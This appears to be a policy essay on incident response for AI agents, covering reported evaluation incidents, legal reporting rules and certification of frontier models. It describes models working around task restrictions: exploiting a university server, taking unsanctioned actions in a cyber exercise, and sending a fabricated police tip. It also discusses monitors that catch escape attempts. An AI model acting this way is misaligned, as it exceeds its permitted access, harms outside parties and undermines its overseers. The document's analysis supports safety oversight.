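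In most of these cases, a model that could not finish its task as given worked around the restriction, a pattern Anthropic calls "persistence". In the terms used for vehicles, normal operation could not continue and the fallback failed. An agent's fallback should usually be to stop and tell the user what blocked it. An assessor can test this by setting tasks that have no permitted solution.

*Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들* (2026), a Korean summary of the report, describes a model that needed a tool for a scientific analysis. When the tool returned an error, the model exploited a flaw in a university's server to run the calculation there. Anthropic thinks that clearer instructions about targets, permitted actions and network limits might have prevented some of the failures, but it points out that users give agents ambiguous tasks every day.

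Recovery is difficult in such a case because the damaged system belongs to somebody else. The delivery company can send a van for its robot, but a developer that logs into a stranger's server to repair the damage would be intruding a second time. The developer can tell the owner what the agent did, hand over the logs, and offer help or money. Anthropic notified each government agency involved and briefed the White House. A plan therefore needs to provide for a record of every outside system an agent changed and assign someone to find the owners.

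Finding these cases can take a long search. According to the Korean summary, Anthropic began in July with records of security tests that should have had no internet access, then moved on to tests that were deliberately given it. It is now also checking records of internal use and training environments. Outsiders can help, as the shopkeeper did in the delivery company's case. The operator of one of the link-shortening services also reported the activity.

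Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) discusses a hacking exercise run by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. With so few runs, the underlying rate could be between about 11% and 35%. The institute had allowed internet access and the usual cyber safeguards were off, so this rate does not describe ordinary use. The incident does show that the tests themselves needed a contingency plan.

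### The false police tip

On 18 July 2026, a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages when it submitted a tip from an invented witness to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police, who learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October.

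Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its own logs on 28 September. By the measures used for the delivery robots, detection took 72 days and notification another nine. The police called the delay in detection and reporting "unacceptable", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). Faster notification would have saved about a week, so the main weakness was the missing trigger.

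The model's instructions ruled out buying things, opening or signing in to accounts, giving personal details and making destructive submissions, but they did not rule out sending forms in general. Lists of known dangers often leave such gaps. A trigger based on the effect, such as "the agent is about to send information to an outside organisation", would have covered the police form even if nobody had anticipated murder tips.

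Such a trigger takes up staff time. In a hypothetical case where 10,000 test runs produced 3,000 form submissions and a person spent one minute on each, the review would take 50 hours. The company could instead block every submission, use copies of the websites, or hold back only forms addressed to police, courts and emergency services. For a test on random pages, blocking every submission seems best, since nobody needs a real form to arrive.

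Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, dated 31 August, describes a new control. When a classifier detects that a model is aggressively trying to escape a test environment, or has unexpectedly reached the internet, the control blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. It would probably not have caught the police tip, because that model was meant to have internet access and was not trying to escape. In October Anthropic decided to keep live access off in all internal evaluations until it had confirmed that its monitoring would "reliably catch behaviors like these".

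### When a model is withdrawn

If a developer withdraws a dangerous model, thousands of companies that rely on it may have to stop work. Some will have a backup from another supplier that runs on the same model, so both systems will fail together. This is a common-cause failure, and it is easy to miss in the contract. A hospital that depends on an agent for appointments should know which model its backup uses, and rehearse a day without the agent or the backup.

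Going back to the previous model may not solve the problem, because the customer's instructions and software may no longer suit it. Knight Capital lost more money after restoring old code. The earlier model may also have the same fault. A developer can sometimes keep part of the service running, which is called degraded operation. For example, it might switch off an agent's ability to spend money but still let it answer questions. This gives customers a reason not to resist an emergency withdrawal.

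People can also become attached to a model. When OpenAI replaced several older models in ChatGPT with GPT-5 in August 2025, users objected so strongly that the company restored GPT-4o to paying customers within days. This was a commercial matter, but the same pressure could arise after a withdrawal for safety. As with the delivery robots, someone who is not responsible for sales should decide when the model returns.

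### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on providers of the most powerful general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Providers must evaluate their models, reduce "systemic" risks, protect the models from theft, and report serious incidents and possible corrective measures. These duties are separate from the postponed requirements for high-risk systems, such as the robustness rule in Article 15.

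The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which independent experts drew up and published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance. A company that signs its safety chapter writes a framework for managing severe risks and sends the EU's AI Office a report on each model before putting it on the market. A first incident report is due within two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm. The security provisions call for staff who can respond to breaches and recover from them. For other kinds of misbehaviour, the Code mainly requires companies to assess risks beforehand and report incidents afterwards. It does not require a rehearsed response plan. The AI Office does not approve a model before release, though the Commission can later require a provider to restrict or withdraw it.

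California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. According to TensorFeed, it covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Those developers must publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how they identify and respond to "critical safety incidents". They must report such an incident to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if anyone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation, but no official approves the framework or the model.

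OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for both the Californian and the European rules, is one example of a response to this duty. It says the company has an AI Safety Incident Response Plan and summarises how staff detect an incident, grade its severity, investigate, contain the harm and report it. The summary gives no time limit for containment, does not name who may stop a model, and does not mention exercises to test the plan. The plan itself may cover these points, but a customer or city official cannot tell from the published text.

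New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, was written to take effect on 1 January 2027. It largely follows California's approach and sets a 72-hour deadline for reports. There appears to be no equivalent federal law. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* was still urging governments to enact safety and security requirements and to strengthen the public institutions that test models before release.

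| Rule | Response plan | Incident report | Approval before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | For security breaches; no rehearsed plan for other incidents | 2 to 15 days under the Code | None |
| California, SB 53 | A published description of the response | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger | None |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | A published description of the response | 72 hours | None |

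The false police tip would probably not have been reportable under any of these rules. California's definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophic risk, and the European one requires serious harm. The public learned of the tip because Anthropic chose to publish it. OpenAI has also begun to disclose lesser events, and *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that the company introduced an internal process for raising them. Most of the public evidence about contingency plans for AI agents comes from voluntary disclosure, which a company can stop at any time.

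### Whether frontier models should be certified

The main argument for certification is a comparison with other hazardous industries. A nuclear operator has to rehearse its emergency plan in front of outside evaluators to get a full-power licence. AI developers now describe their most capable models as a serious hazard, yet they decide for themselves when to train, pause and release them. OpenAI requires one safety review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before public release. Its own committees oversee the process, and a company under commercial pressure has reasons to judge its own evidence sufficient.

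Developers have already accepted part of this argument. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation organisation METR, lists commitments to halt development if dangerous capabilities appear before protections are ready. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on 28 September 2026, goes further, arguing that structured safety documentation should be required before certain kinds of frontier training runs continue. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) suggests that governments consider using safety cases to judge compliance with future regulation.

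The first objection to demanding a complete safety case is that nobody has defined the hazards of frontier AI well enough, whereas an assessor of brakes knows what counts as a failure. OpenAI's governance framework defines loss of control as the inability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, but describes most of its risk levels for this as "exploratory". In its September paper, the company calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says that the complexity added by each new level of capability makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) compares safety cases for frontier AI with those in safety-critical industries and argues for rethinking the foundations of the frontier AI cases. An authority that demanded a complete argument today might receive a long document with little substance,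 as the reviewers of the Nimrod aircraft's safety case did.

A general-purpose model also has no natural operational design domain. The same model may write poems, run a warehouse and look for software flaws, so a test in one setting is weak evidence of how it will behave in the others. Models change quickly too. If approval took four months and a developer released a new version every two, the developer would replace each version before officials finished assessing it. Slow approval could also delay repairs, and the cost of approval might leave only the largest companies able to compete.

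These objections are strong against certifying a model as safe, but much weaker against approving an organisation's ability to respond. Even without a complete theory of what might go wrong, an assessor can measure the time from alert to halt, the share of running copies that a halt reaches, and the time needed to notify an outsider. The staff and the halt system also last longer than any one model, though the developer would have to repeat the tests after a major change.

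Such tests are cheaper to run on software than on a reactor or a fleet of cars. If stopping and restarting a job takes ten minutes, the 299 successful trials needed to show 99% reliability would take about 50 hours. The trials would have to cover different kinds of job, times of day and staff on duty. An assessor could also plant a harmless breach without warning and time how long people take to decide what to do.

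The approval would have to come earlier for an AI model than it does for a car. The Hugging Face break-in and the September connection happened during testing and training, and the models mainly responsible were research models that no certificate for public release would have covered. The model that sent the police tip was already on sale, but it sent the tip during one of Anthropic's own tests, which such a certificate might not have covered either. It would make more sense to require a tested plan before a company trains or tests a model above a certain level of capability, and to review the plan again before release.

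Developers would still have no tested response to some events, above all the theft of a very capable model's files. Once copies are running on unknown computers, the developer cannot halt, repair or recall them. The developer should be free to say so in its plan, so that the authority can concentrate on preventing the theft, or refuse permission to train the model until the protection is good enough.
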